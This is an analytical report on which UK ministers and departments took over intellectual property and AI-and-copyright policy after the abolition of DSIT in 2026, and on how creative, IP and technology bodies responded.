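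The publication's readers had reason to care, because Narayan had been the minister for intellectual property for the previous ten months. The headline could mean that Burnham had taken intellectual property away from Narayan, or that the government had not yet said who was responsible for it. The official documents from those three days show which was more likely only if such documents would normally have mentioned intellectual property.

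### What the official documents left out

*Ministerial Appointments* does not contain the terms "intellectual property" or "copyright", even in the final version of 23 July, which covers the whole government down to the assistant whips. However, the list gives posts and departments, not duties. It mentions AI because AI is in Narayan's title. Most junior ministers are listed with only a rank and a department, so the list does not show who is responsible for railways or prisons policy either.

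*Ministerial appointments* (2025), the September list from the previous reshuffle, gives Narayan's role only as "Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State" in DSIT. It doesn't mention AI or intellectual property, although he was about to become the minister for intellectual property. The list was therefore a poor guide to his duties, which came to include both.

The government updated the July list late on 21 July, moving Narayan to BIST and adding Chris McDonald, the MP for Stockton North, as another minister of state in that department. McDonald turned out to be the next minister for intellectual property, though his entry did not mention that role.

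Baroness Smith's written statement was a better place to look, since it was meant to tell Parliament which work was going where. Markson's account of it covers details such as the future of civil service pensions and the Public Sector Fraud Authority. Carey quoted the passages on AI at length. *Prime Minister announces restructure of Whitehall*, a summary by the caravan trade body NCC for its members, goes through the changes department by department. None of the three accounts mentions intellectual property, copyright or the IPO. The fact sheet is firmer evidence, because a summary can leave out a line its author thought minor.

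The fact sheet doesn't mention them either, though it covers matters as small as which agency will manage the Government Car Service. It reassigns AI strategy, the AI Security Institute, online safety and digital identity policy. A section on DCMS, which describes culture and technology as "inseparable", would have been a natural place to mention the law that the two industries were arguing over. The final section, on DSIT itself, says the department's functions will be redistributed but doesn't list them.

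This omission is harder to explain than the one in the list of appointments, because readers would expect a fact sheet about departmental responsibilities to cover an agency whose parent department was disappearing. But the fact sheet also omits UK Research and Innovation, which funds much of the country's science and had a research and development budget of £9.22 billion. Nobody concluded from this that the government had forgotten about science funding. More likely, officials wrote a short document about Burnham's priorities and left the rest for later.

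On 21 July Lord Clement-Jones put an urgent question about the end of DSIT. The text in the Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026) lists four bodies whose future he asked about: the AI Safety Institute (the earlier name of the AI Security Institute), the Sovereign AI Fund, the Government Digital Service and UK Research and Innovation. The IPO was not among them. In reply, Baroness Anderson, answering for the government, told peers where each of the four would go, according to Computer Weekly and City AM. She also pointed to the "dedicated minister" for AI who would attend Cabinet.

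### Sixteen days and thirty-one days

In practice, the government announces the minister for intellectual property separately, some time after a reshuffle, as it did with both Narayan and McDonald. Those delays suggest how much anyone could have learned on the first day.

| | Narayan, 2025 | McDonald, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the department | 7 September | 21 July |
| Official notice of intellectual property role | 23 September | 21 August |
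| Gap | 16 days | 31 days |

Narayan had no officially announced role in intellectual property for the first sixteen days of his previous job, but he still got the role. A similar wait was to be expected in July 2026 whether he was keeping the subject or losing it, so on 21 July the missing mention was very weak evidence that he had lost it.

McDonald's wait was almost twice as long as Narayan's, but two cases are too few to establish what is normal, and the circumstances were different, so the longer wait does not show that the new government cared less about intellectual property. In 2025 Narayan joined an existing department. *Kanishka Narayan MP appointed Minister with responsibility for IP* (2025), from CITMA, which represents trade mark attorneys, noted that he replaced Feryal Clark, who had been the department's minister for intellectual property for just over a year. The trade press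 reported his role before the official notice. *UK gets new IP minister following cabinet reshuffle* (Bolger, 2025) appeared in World IP Review on 8 September, the day after Narayan's appointment. *UK Gov't Names New IP Minister Amid AI Growth Push* (Austin, 2025) reported it as news on 23 September, when the government made it official.

In 2025 people in the field knew who their minister was within a day, and the notice that came later was a formality. In 2026 there was no obvious successor, because the department and its posts were new. On 21 July World IP Review reported that nobody had mentioned intellectual property, whereas ten months earlier it had been able to name the minister by the same stage. That contrast was a better reason for concern than the wording of any official document.

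The confusion went well beyond intellectual property. On 24 July BIST would not confirm that McDonald was the science minister, although the Labour Party had announced it, and officials said nothing had been decided, according to Times Higher Education's *McDonald seen as likely science minister amid reshuffle confusion* (2026). The Commons science committee then wrote to three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams would go. On 4 August, two weeks after the announcement, Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported the committee's concern about ministerial portfolios. It is not surprising that intellectual property had to wait if BIST had not settled who was responsible for science.

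The wait still meant that rights holders went a month without official notice of which minister to approach. Kendall had promised a consultation on digital replicas for that summer.

### The published list of duties

The government answered the question on 21 August, when it confirmed in *New Minister with responsibility for IP* (2026) that McDonald had taken on intellectual property. By then he had the fuller title of Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment and a joint post in BIST and the health department. Adam Williams, the IPO's chief executive, said he looked forward to working for McDonald "within the newly formed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade". Intellectual property therefore went to the department where Narayan holds half of his job, but to a colleague of the same rank.

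*The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* later listed Narayan's own duties, with nine under BIST, including AI policy, robotics and semiconductors, and five under the Cabinet Office, including AI strategy and the AI Security Institute. Neither group includes intellectual property, copyright or the IPO. The omission matters because the same kind of list for his previous post included the IPO as one of six duties. He kept semiconductors and the AI Security Institute in his new job, but not the IPO or online safety.

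"AI policy" is broad enough to cover some questions about training on copyright works. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a House of Commons letter of 13 October, the chair of the culture committee was still asking which minister led on the subject. Responsibility for intellectual property as a whole clearly moved from Narayan, who held it until 20 July, to McDonald, who held it by 21 August. The change World IP Review noticed on the first day was therefore a real transfer.

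## Who became responsible for AI and copyright after DSIT was abolished?

BIST is probably the department in charge of AI and copyright, but as of early December 2026 the government does not appear to have said so publicly or named a lead minister. Three ministers of state could plausibly lead on the issue. Chris McDonald oversees the Intellectual Property Office, Kanishka Narayan is responsible for AI policy, and Ian Murray is the minister for the creative industries.

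### Where DSIT's work went

BIST, DCMS and the Cabinet Office took over DSIT's responsibilities, according to a two-sentence government notice on the old department's web page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Narayan's duties are listed on his own page, and McDonald's are on *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment)*, the government's page for his post. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) is the best guide to the culture department. The department produced this organisation chart for its select committee in September, together with a list of its public bodies. Murray's new title, Minister for Creative Industries, Media and Online Safety, appears in a House of Commons letter from October.

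| Function | Department | Minister | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Cabinet Office | Narayan | *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* |
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Narayan | *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* |
| AI policy | BIST | Narayan | *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* |
| Data infrastructure | BIST | Narayan | *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* |
| IPO | BIST | McDonald | *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment)* |
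| Copyright Tribunal | BIST | McDonald | *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment)* |
| Creative industries | DCMS, as before | Murray | DCMS (department); House of Commons (minister) |
| Online safety | DCMS | Murray | *Machinery of Government changes* (department); House of Commons (minister) |
| Data policy | DCMS | Unconfirmed; Murray until July | DCMS (department) |

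Narayan is responsible for both AI strategy and AI policy, but for different departments. In the Cabinet Office he also covers the use of AI in the public sector, a new AI Taskforce and an AI Economics Institute shared with the Treasury. His BIST duties are closer to industrial policy, and include computing power for researchers, robotics and AI Growth Zones (areas the government has picked for new data centres). It is unclear from either list of duties how AI strategy differs from AI policy.

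Narayan leads the Taskforce but Lord Vallance chairs it, according to *Kanishka Narayan*, an analysis by the political monitoring company Dods Political Intelligence. The Taskforce reports to both Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. A publisher who wants the AI strategy to protect copyright therefore has to persuade at least two people, neither of whom oversees the IPO.

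In the table, "data infrastructure" probably means data centres, since it comes just before AI Growth Zones in Narayan's list. Data policy, which has its own row, concerns who may use and share data. Murray was responsible for data policy at DSIT, according to an earlier version of his government page, *The Rt Hon Ian Murray MP*, but his new title does not mention data. The officials who work on it appear to have moved to DCMS, whose chart includes a Data Economy team and the Government Chief Data Officer.

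DCMS also took over responsibility for the Information Commission, the renamed data protection regulator. Opponents of the opt-out had wanted this regulator to enforce disclosure by AI developers. If a future government revived that idea, DCMS would be responsible for the regulator and BIST for the IPO.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that most of DSIT's functions were going back to where they had been before 2023. That is true of the IPO, which belonged to the business department until DSIT took it over. The institute also warned that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, pay changes and lost productivity.

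The move was still unfinished in September. The DCMS chart is labelled "interim" and lists separate chief operating officers for the former DCMS and the former DSIT, with the DSIT post vacant. On 11 September Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that ministers had admitted parts of DSIT still had no department to move to. The government had confirmed where the IPO would go three weeks earlier.

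### The ministers and their other work

McDonald's page lists eleven subjects, from quantum technology to access to finance, but neither copyright nor intellectual property is among them. It also lists nine public bodies, including the IPO, the Copyright Tribunal, the Met Office, the British Business Bank and UK Research and Innovation. He shares responsibility for the Office for Life Sciences through his second post, in the health department. Before entering Parliament in 2024, he spent twenty years in the steel industry, mainly in research, and he was minister for industry until the reshuffle.

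Murray already knew the copyright dispute. From September 2025 he had held posts in both DCMS, where he covered the creative industries, media and the arts, and DSIT, where he covered data, digital identity and public sector reform. The government's page for his DCMS post, *Minister of State (Minister for Creative Industries, Media and Arts)*, shows that the post ended in 2026. His new title drops the arts and adds online safety, which had been Narayan's responsibility.

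Lisa Nandy, Murray's boss, stayed on as culture secretary, while Burnham sacked Liz Kendall and gave the culture department some of Kendall's responsibilities, according to *Andy Burnham’s new Cabinet* (2026), a guide by the trade network Bristol Creative Industries for its members. Creative businesses therefore still had a secretary of state who knew the subject, but on copyright they had to start again with Jonathan Reynolds, who runs BIST.

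Before July, Murray worked for both DSIT and DCMS. Now none of the three ministers of state seems to work for both BIST and DCMS, since Narayan's other department is the Cabinet Office and McDonald's is the health department. Narayan would have worked for both if he had stayed in the joint DCMS post that the government listed for him on the first evening. Ministers can work together without a joint post, but it takes more arranging.

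Burnham also abolished the cabinet committee for digital and technology, where Reynolds and Nandy might have settled a disagreement about AI training. Cabinet committees are small groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that Burnham had cut the number of committees and sub-committees from twelve to seven. None of the remaining committees has a specific brief for science or technology. If the two ministers disagreed, they would have to take the matter to a committee with a broader remit, settle it between themselves or ask the prime minister to decide. Cabinet committees meet in private, so it is hard to know whether the abolished one ever dealt with copyright.

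### The schemes that supply data

The government has two schemes that could lawfully provide AI developers with training material. They are relevant to licensing, which works better when the material is organised.

The National Data Library is a programme to make public bodies' data easier to share and use. The government page *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) places it under the Government Chief Data Officer in DCMS. DSIT had set up the advisory group in September 2025, with members from universities, industry and charities, to comment on the library's design and any legal obstacles to sharing data. The group had no power to make decisions. It ended in September 2026, but its members had joined for twelve months, so this may have been unrelated to the reorganisation.

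The Creative Content Exchange, a planned marketplace for digitised cultural material, is closer to the copyright dispute. A museum might use it to license scans of its collection to an AI company. In the March statement to UK Parliament, ministers traced the exchange to the government's plan for the creative industries, which makes DCMS the natural department to run it. DCMS is also responsible for many of the institutions with large collections, including the British Library, the British Museum and the Natural History Museum. However, no official document since July seems to confirm which department or minister is in charge.

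If DCMS has the exchange, it has both of the government's main sources of data for AI, while BIST has the computing power and the copyright officials. A developer who wanted to use a British data centre to train a model on a museum's photographs could need help from both departments.

### Overseeing the IPO and leading on policy

A department that sponsors a public body is responsible for it within government, but the duties involved vary. For Ofcom, the communications regulator, DCMS said its secretary of state appoints the chair and most of the non-executive board members, and lays Ofcom's annual report and accounts before Parliament. A sponsoring department does not necessarily lead on every policy the body works on.

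The minister responsible for the Intellectual Property Office (IPO) has usually also led on AI and copyright, because IPO staff advise ministers on copyright law. The list of duties on McDonald's page does not mention AI and copyright, but Narayan's old page did not either, and he was responsible for the subject through the IPO. The omission is therefore weak evidence that someone else leads on it.

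Narayan was also the AI minister, though, so he was responsible for the subject whether the government treated it as a copyright question or an AI question. Now the responsible minister depends on how the issue is classified. A novelist's complaint about a chatbot involves copyright, which belongs with McDonald; the regulation of AI companies, which looks like Narayan's responsibility; and writers' livelihoods, which look like Murray's.

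The best evidence that BIST leads on AI and copyright is its reply to a petition on Parliament's website. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. It had more than 10,000 signatures by 12 August, which obliged the government to respond. The government replied on 27 August, six days after confirming McDonald as the minister for intellectual property. BIST signed the reply, which repeated the plan to examine transparency as part of the review announced in March.

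BIST replied, although DCMS or the Cabinet Office could have done so instead. Its reply covered the government's whole position on copyright and AI, including licensing and digital replicas, and not just BIST's own part of it. But no minister's name is on the reply, and McDonald and Narayan both work at BIST, so it doesn't show which of them was responsible.

The department that answers an MP's question is not always the one responsible for the subject. In October 2025 Narayan answered for DSIT, as expected, when an MP asked about enforcing copyright against AI developers. But in March 2026 Murray (2026) answered a copyright question addressed to the culture secretary, although DSIT was responsible for copyright law at the time. He only pointed to the progress update already published and the report due two days later. The petition reply is a better guide because people who sign a petition,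 unlike MPs, do not choose which department to ask.

DCMS's description of its role also suggests that BIST became responsible. In October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the culture committee, reported that the department had said it would work with other departments on AI and copyright. If DCMS were in charge, it would more likely have said that other departments were working with it.

There is some evidence on the other side. The September chart shows a part of DCMS called "Creative Industries and AI", so the department has a senior official whose job covers both. It is not clear from the chart what the team does. It might argue the creators' case on copyright within government, help film and games companies use AI, or both. The department's list of public bodies is more informative. It marks Ofcom and the Information Commission as having moved from DSIT, but does not include the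 IPO or the Copyright Tribunal.

Equity, the performers' union, addressed *Protect Performers*, its Megaphone UK petition for a new right over voices and appearances, to Nandy. Performers have good reason to approach the culture secretary whoever leads on copyright, so the petition does not show who does.

Narayan is the other possibility, because "AI policy" could include rules on what developers may copy. In a letter about AI regulation on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules should respond as AI developed. He put safety and security first and did not mention copyright, so the letter does not establish whether he was responsible for it.

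McDonald is the most likely lead of the three, since the government has confirmed him as the minister for intellectual property and he oversees the officials who know copyright law. This is an inference from ministers' responsibilities, and the government could have made another arrangement without publishing it.

### Dinenage's letter to Murray

In a House of Commons letter to Murray on 13 October, twelve weeks after Burnham took office, Dinenage wrote that it "remains unclear which minister and department have lead responsibility" for AI and copyright. She asked him six questions. The first was where ministerial responsibility now sat, and the second was what DCMS ministers and officials were doing to make sure the AI strategy took account of copyright and creators' interests. The other four were about work the government had promised in March.

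Dinenage was worried that the government would overlook the creative industries as it developed its AI strategy. The Cabinet Office is responsible for that strategy, so DCMS can influence it only by persuading the Cabinet Office.

Her committee scrutinises DCMS, so Murray was the natural minister to ask, whether or not she thought he was in charge. When she wrote, the government had already announced McDonald's role and BIST had answered the petition, yet the chair of the committee that follows the creative industries still did not consider the matter settled. She may also have had her own view and wanted a minister to commit to an answer in writing, which is a common reason for such letters.

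She asked for a reply by 30 October, but neither Murray nor the committee appears to have published one by early December. There also seem to be no written answers to MPs since September showing who now takes questions on AI and copyright. The departments might not have agreed on a lead, or the reply might only have been late, as another committee chair had already found.

### What changed for parliamentary committees

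Most House of Commons select committees scrutinise a government department's ministers, spending and public bodies. Until July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did this for DSIT, so it could question Narayan about AI, the IPO and copyright together. When Burnham abolished the department, the committee lost most of what it was set up to scrutinise.

Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, was the first to write. His letter to Reynolds, the committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026), is dated 22 July, two days after the new government took office. According to a summary by the parliamentary monitoring site Beyond the Vote, *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026), Byrne asked for a full list of the department's policy areas, teams and ministers, including any ministers it shared with other departments.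 He also asked about its budget, the liabilities it had inherited from DSIT and the location of its headquarters. A complete answer would have shown where copyright policy had gone, but Reynolds does not appear to have published one.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Reynolds, Nandy and Louise Haigh, the Cabinet Office minister, on 3 August. The committee published her letter the next day as *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026). By then a list of where DSIT's teams were going had reached the press, but ministers had not confirmed it. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reports that she asked whether the list was accurate, when each team would finish moving and when ministers would publish their final responsibilities. She also asked whether digital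 infrastructure and online safety would keep dedicated ministers. Markson does not mention intellectual property among the letter's subjects.

Onwurah saw merit in the changes' aim of spreading science and technology policy across government, but also a risk of "vital issues slipping down the agenda". She asked for a reply by 21 August. Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy replied jointly on 8 September, eighteen days late, according to the committee's publications page, *Machinery of Government changes*.

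The committee held a hearing on 15 September with six witnesses from think tanks, science organisations and the technology industry, including Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, Royal Society president Sir Paul Nurse and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition. None came from a creative industry body or an intellectual property organisation. The committee's notice for the session, also titled *Machinery of Government changes*, listed AI policy, the Taskforce and research funding as expected topics but did not mention copyright. Onwurah's committee had good reason to concentrate on science, which made up much more of DSIT's work and budget, but it was also the committee that had followed the IPO.

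By then the committee was losing its wider role. Research Agenda reported that the Commons would agree on 14 September to give BIST its own Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. As before the government created DSIT in 2023, the science committee would be called the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. The committee's page on Parliament's website now uses that name.

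The new BIST committee, which Byrne chairs, is therefore formally responsible for scrutinising the IPO. It can call McDonald and Reynolds to explain copyright policy, but it must divide its time between more subjects, including trade, manufacturing and small businesses. Dinenage's committee can question Murray and Nandy about creators. Byrne's committee also has some authority over Narayan, since he is a BIST minister for half of his job. When Byrne wrote to him about AI regulation in September, Narayan replied from the Cabinet Office within a week and said he looked forward to meeting the committee in October.

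Other letters from that month show how the division works in practice. In July Onwurah had written to Kendall and a senior DSIT official about research funding and other matters. Nandy and Reynolds (2026) replied jointly on 9 September because each was now responsible for part of what she had asked about. On 4 September Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who was taking a job at Anthropic and was then chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. On 18 September McDonald (2026) answered her questions about possible conflicts of interest, since BIST sponsors the agency, and left those about AI safety for Narayan to answer separately.

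A committee asking about AI and copyright could easily be referred from one minister to another in the same way. McDonald could explain the law on copying but refer questions about the AI strategy to Narayan and questions about musicians' incomes to Murray. Committees also dealt with two departments before July, but they could ask the same minister about both AI and copyright, and he could not refer either question to a colleague. House of Lords committees are less affected because they generally cover subjects rather than departments. The Lords committee that reported on AI and copyright in March can still call all three ministers.

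## How did the creative industries and the intellectual property profession react?

Few organisations responded publicly to the missing intellectual property brief itself. Creative trade bodies that commented on the reorganisation mostly liked it, while technology trade bodies mostly did not, although some companies were glad to see Narayan promoted. Intellectual property specialists were uneasy in July but more positive once McDonald had the job. Several of the main rights holders' organisations do not appear to have commented. Creators said a lot about AI that summer, mostly repeating what they had asked of the previous government.

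### What creators were already asking for

On 20 July, Burnham's first day in office, the music industry body UK Music (2026) set him five tests, including ruling out any new copyright exception for AI. Its chief executive, Tom Kiehl, said that AI companies should get consent before using music, pay creators properly and be transparent. Ministers had dropped their preference for the opt-out in March, but they had not ruled out new exceptions. They had rejected the broad exception only "at this time" and were still looking at narrower ones.

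Music Week gathered statements from other music bodies on the same day. Workplace Journal's *The Musicians’ Union calls for urgent Government action to support jobs* (2026) reported what the union wanted. Dids Macdonald, who chairs Anti Copying in Design (ACID), a campaigning body for designers, also wrote to Burnham, in a letter dated 20 July (ACID, *Dids Writes to the Prime Minister*, 2026).

| Organisation | Speaker | Request on AI or copyright | Other priorities |
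|---|---|---|---|
| UK Music | Tom Kiehl | No new copyright exceptions for AI | EU touring, ticket touts, local music, the BBC |
| BPI (record labels) | Jo Twist | None in the statement quoted | Working with the government on its new Music Plan |
| Ivors Academy (songwriters and composers) | Roberto Neri | Protect creators' rights, with no mention of AI | A central place for music creators in government strategy |
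| AIM (independent music companies) | Gee Davy | None quoted | Support for small music businesses |
| Musicians' Union | Not named | Stronger copyright, and payment when AI companies train on music | Freelancers' rights, EU touring |
| ACID (designers) | Dids Macdonald | "AI growth must respect IP rights" | Tougher enforcement against copied designs |

None of these requests concerned which minister would be responsible for copyright. The organisations could have raised the question, because the *Financial Times* had already reported that officials were drawing up plans to close DSIT, according to Business Matters' *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (2026). ACID had a direct interest in the answer, because much of ACID's letter was about design law, which the IPO looks after, and the government had not yet named the minister responsible. Macdonald wanted the deliberate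 copying of an unregistered design to become a crime, and complained that many small firms could not afford to enforce their rights.

The demands on AI were also older than the new government, so Burnham would have received requests like these whichever minister looked after intellectual property. openletter.earth's *Open letter to Andy Burnham* (2026), dated 28 June, accused Labour of ignoring the "mass theft" of creative work to train AI models. Burnham was then a newly elected MP, three weeks away from becoming prime minister. Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure of training data probably opened in April, since it was due to close on 29 October and parliamentary petitions normally run for six months. It had 10,463 signatures after the government replied, far short of the 100,000 at which MPs consider a debate.

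### Hopes for the enlarged culture department

Creative UK, which represents the creative industries, gave the new departments their warmest response. In an undated article written once the main appointments were known, *What Andy Burnham’s First Cabinet Means for the Cultural and Creative Industries*, it said that reuniting digital and creative policy in DCMS "could create a more coherent policy environment" for resolving AI and copyright. It was pleased that Lisa Nandy had stayed as culture secretary, since she had overseen the government's plan for the creative industries. It also had some praise for DSIT, and expected BIST to strengthen the links between innovation and creative content.

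Creative UK's hope for copyright depended on DCMS having more influence over it than the department turned out to have. The article listed DCMS's new responsibilities as online safety, digital foundations, information resilience and skills. Copyright law was not among them, and the IPO went to BIST. DCMS may now have more influence in arguments about technology, but as before July, it has to persuade another department to change copyright law.

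Not everyone in the sector shared Creative UK's confidence in Nandy. An academic comment published by Newcastle University (2026) on 10 August described some scepticism about her and a view that she was better at diagnosing problems than delivering solutions. It also suggested that Burnham had kept her because they were allies with similar instincts. Tech Policy Press' *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) called DCMS "traditionally a minnow" with little political clout. The department had just acquired the Government Digital Service and full oversight of Ofcom, and it had to take a proposed social media ban for teenagers through Parliament. Nandy would have to divide her attention between these responsibilities and copyright.

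The PPA, which represents magazine and business publishers, asked officials who would be in charge of AI and copyright. In *Changes to Government and the implications* (2026), it told members that it was still waiting for final confirmation but understood that the issue would "sit with Kanishka Narayan" at BIST.

That counts against the inference that McDonald leads on this. The PPA was in touch with officials who had been overseeing the government's AI work, whereas the inference about McDonald rests mainly on published lists of responsibilities. But the PPA's note is undated and does not mention McDonald, so it probably came before the government confirmed his role on 21 August. The plan may have changed before that confirmation, or the officials may have meant that Narayan would handle AI policy while McDonald handled the law. If the PPA was right, Narayan gave up patents and trade marks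 but kept the part of his old job that publishers cared about most.

The association also thought that having digital policy in the same department as the media would help, particularly with regulating online platforms. It expected the change of ministers to delay existing work but not end it, and thought new people might change the policy on some subjects, including AI. It had heard talk of a revised AI strategy that focused less on American companies and more on British ownership, though it described the details as speculative. A government less anxious to please American developers might be more willing to make them pay for training material, but it might also want to make training cheaper for British developers.

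Bristol Creative Industries was more neutral. On 21 July it reported that Narayan would attend Cabinet meetings, noted that the copyright debate was continuing, and invited members to send in about 100 words each on what Burnham should do. It did not point out that the announcement left out intellectual property.

### Organisations that did not comment

Four organisations with an obvious interest in the reorganisation do not appear to have published statements on it between July and October: the Publishers Association, the Society of Authors, the News Media Association, and the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of rights holders' organisations.

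At least two publishing trade bodies had responded to the government's March announcement. The News Media Association (2026), which represents newspaper publishers, responded to Kendall's statement on 18 March, the day she made it. Its chief executive, Owen Meredith, welcomed the end of the "unworkable" opt-out and wanted ministers to rule out other exceptions quickly, particularly one for science and research or for commercial research. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, also responded, according to the International Publishers Association's *Copyright update UK government statement on copyright and AI*.

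Those that stayed silent may have thought a change of departments mattered less than a change of policy. They may also have been in touch with officials privately, as the PPA was. Until 21 August they had no confirmed minister for intellectual property to welcome or criticise, and by then a statement about the July announcement would have looked late. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they were content, but it does suggest that the missing brief caused no public outcry among rights holders.

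### The intellectual property profession

The clearest evidence of a complaint about the omission is a World IP Review article of 21 July, which mentions "fresh calls" for stronger representation. The omission gave the profession a new reason to repeat an existing demand. A day earlier, Speight (2026) had reported in *What UK intellectual property wants from the new prime minister* that organisations' wishlists included greater powers for the intellectual property minister, AI protections and a remedy for the IPO's "misfiring" technology.

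Without a subscription, readers can see only each article's headline and summary. Neither summary names the organisations, which could be major professional bodies or a handful of firms. Non-subscribers can also see only the headline and summary of World IP Review's *Are you listening, Prime Minister?*, published on 24 July. In it, three intellectual property lawyers warned that Britain's success depended on getting AI regulation, funding and commercialisation right quickly. The summary does not mention which minister should be responsible.

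The profession had some reason to want a stronger minister. CITMA's *Government announces new IP Minister* (2026) lists the thirteen people who held the post before McDonald, going back to 2010. Three of them (George Freeman, Chris Skidmore and Jo Johnson) held it twice, and the average spell lasted about a year, so ministers often left before a long piece of work was finished. The AI and copyright consultation opened under Feryal Clark. Narayan was the minister when the government reported on it, and he left before most of the work promised in that report was due.

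People in the field were also used to one minister handling both AI and intellectual property. World IP Review introduced Viscount Camrose as the minister for both in March 2023, according to a link in its article *UK appoints ex-engineer as new intellectual property Minister*. In May 2026 the publication reported that Narayan had told delegates the government was treating intellectual property as a strategic economic tool, with a focus on AI, enforcement and finance.

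The regulatory news service MLex recorded the change of mood over the following month. In *UK intellectual property policy outlook uncertain after departmental overhaul*, published on 22 July, Clarke-Williams (2026) expected the government to keep its emphasis on economic growth but could say little else about where policy was heading. In *New UK minister for IP, Chris McDonald, wins industry welcome for experience*, published on 21 August, Clarke-Williams (2026) reported that industry had "broadly" welcomed the appointment. This article is also for subscribers, and its free opening does not say who welcomed McDonald or which part of his experience they liked. He is a chemical engineer who ran a research institute, so he had probably dealt more with patents than copyright.

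In CITMA's response, which is public in full, its president, Daniel Hardman-Smart, welcomed McDonald and said there was work to do on "unusual filing patterns and tribunal delays". He did not mention AI or copyright. CITMA is a trade mark attorneys' institute whose members depend on the IPO to process applications and settle disputes promptly, so the omission is understandable, but his welcome is little evidence of how copyright specialists felt. Professional bodies also have to work with whoever gets the job and rarely greet a new minister with a complaint.

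McDonald's appointment partly met the demand for a more senior minister. He is a minister of state, one rank higher than Narayan was when responsible for the IPO. However, the IPO is only one of McDonald's many responsibilities, and he does not attend Cabinet. His higher rank does not necessarily give him the greater powers that Speight's organisations wanted.

### The technology industry

Technology companies were the loudest critics of the reorganisation and began objecting before it happened. TechUK and the Startup Coalition published a letter against abolishing DSIT on Saturday 18 July, two days before Burnham took office, according to The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026). Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* names the signatories as Julian David, techUK's chief executive, and Dom Hallas.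 They argued that DSIT gave the industry "a single front door" in government and a champion in Cabinet, and that breaking it up would cause delays when speed mattered.

The technology industry's letter listed the same four parts of DSIT's work that Lord Clement-Jones asked about in the House of Lords on 21 July, and used the same out-of-date name for the AI Security Institute. He may well have taken his list from the letter. If so, the IPO was missing from the first parliamentary question about DSIT's future partly because the letter did not mention it.

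The tech industry had less reason than rights holders to worry about the IPO. Copyright law had not changed, and large developers could keep training their models abroad. The passages of the letter that Business Matters quoted do not mention copyright. *Chris McDonald named Science Minister at newly formed DBIST* (2026), which techUK published on 31 July, before the government had announced his full list of duties, does not mention it either. In it, techUK looked forward to discussing research funding and Britain's part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Many of techUK's members have a strong interest in text and data mining, but the trade body did not ask for a copyright exception on either occasion.

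Some people in the industry disagreed about DSIT. Atif Syed, founder of the robotics company Wootzano, thought the department badly needed an overhaul. In a Bluesky post quoted by Tech Policy Press, Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, said DSIT's failings included low morale, constant restructuring and too much deference to American technology companies. Many creators would have agreed with the last criticism. The "single front door" that techUK wanted to keep was the department in charge of copyright law, and creators had spent more than a year fighting its plan for an opt-out.

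Narayan's promotion was more popular. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud computing company Civo, thought that an AI minister with access to Cabinet decisions could break down barriers between departments, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. But he warned against a pause while departments reorganised. Andy McLean of the UK Semiconductor Centre called the promotion a "positive signal". Narayan responded with a post on X about AI's potential to reindustrialise Britain, and acknowledged public worries about jobs and the pace of change. The parts ITPro quoted do not mention creators or copyright.

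The industry's fears about delay and overloaded ministers also apply to copyright. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told City AM that science, AI and innovation would not "get a look-in" at a business department that also had to handle workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy. Copyright now competes with the same subjects for attention at BIST, and it is smaller than any of them. In Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah similarly said that all the receiving departments might lack the capacity to give their new subjects enough attention.

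Others expected coordination problems. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that critics thought legislation could stall, while supporters thought the new structure might eventually be more joined up. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Tech Policy Press that people in the field would have to "speak with three times as many people as they did before". That is easier for a large AI company with a team of lobbyists than for a society of illustrators. Coldicutt also predicted that Jonathan Reynolds would concentrate on attracting foreign investment, which could make him wary of rules that AI companies disliked.

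### Keeley's article and Dinenage's interview

Two parliamentary committee chairs made the most detailed public arguments about copyright in the months after the reorganisation. One of them, Baroness Keeley, chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had reported on copyright in March. She addressed the prime minister in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026), which *Rolling Stone UK* published on 17 August, four days before the government confirmed McDonald's role. The Parliament magazine *The House* republished the article.

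She argued that AI companies, most of them American, harm creators twice, by training on their work without paying and by undercutting their commissions with AI output. She gave no figure for the losses. Her committee said the UK could either become a centre for responsible AI development based on licensing or drift into accepting unlicensed use, with the profits going to American companies.

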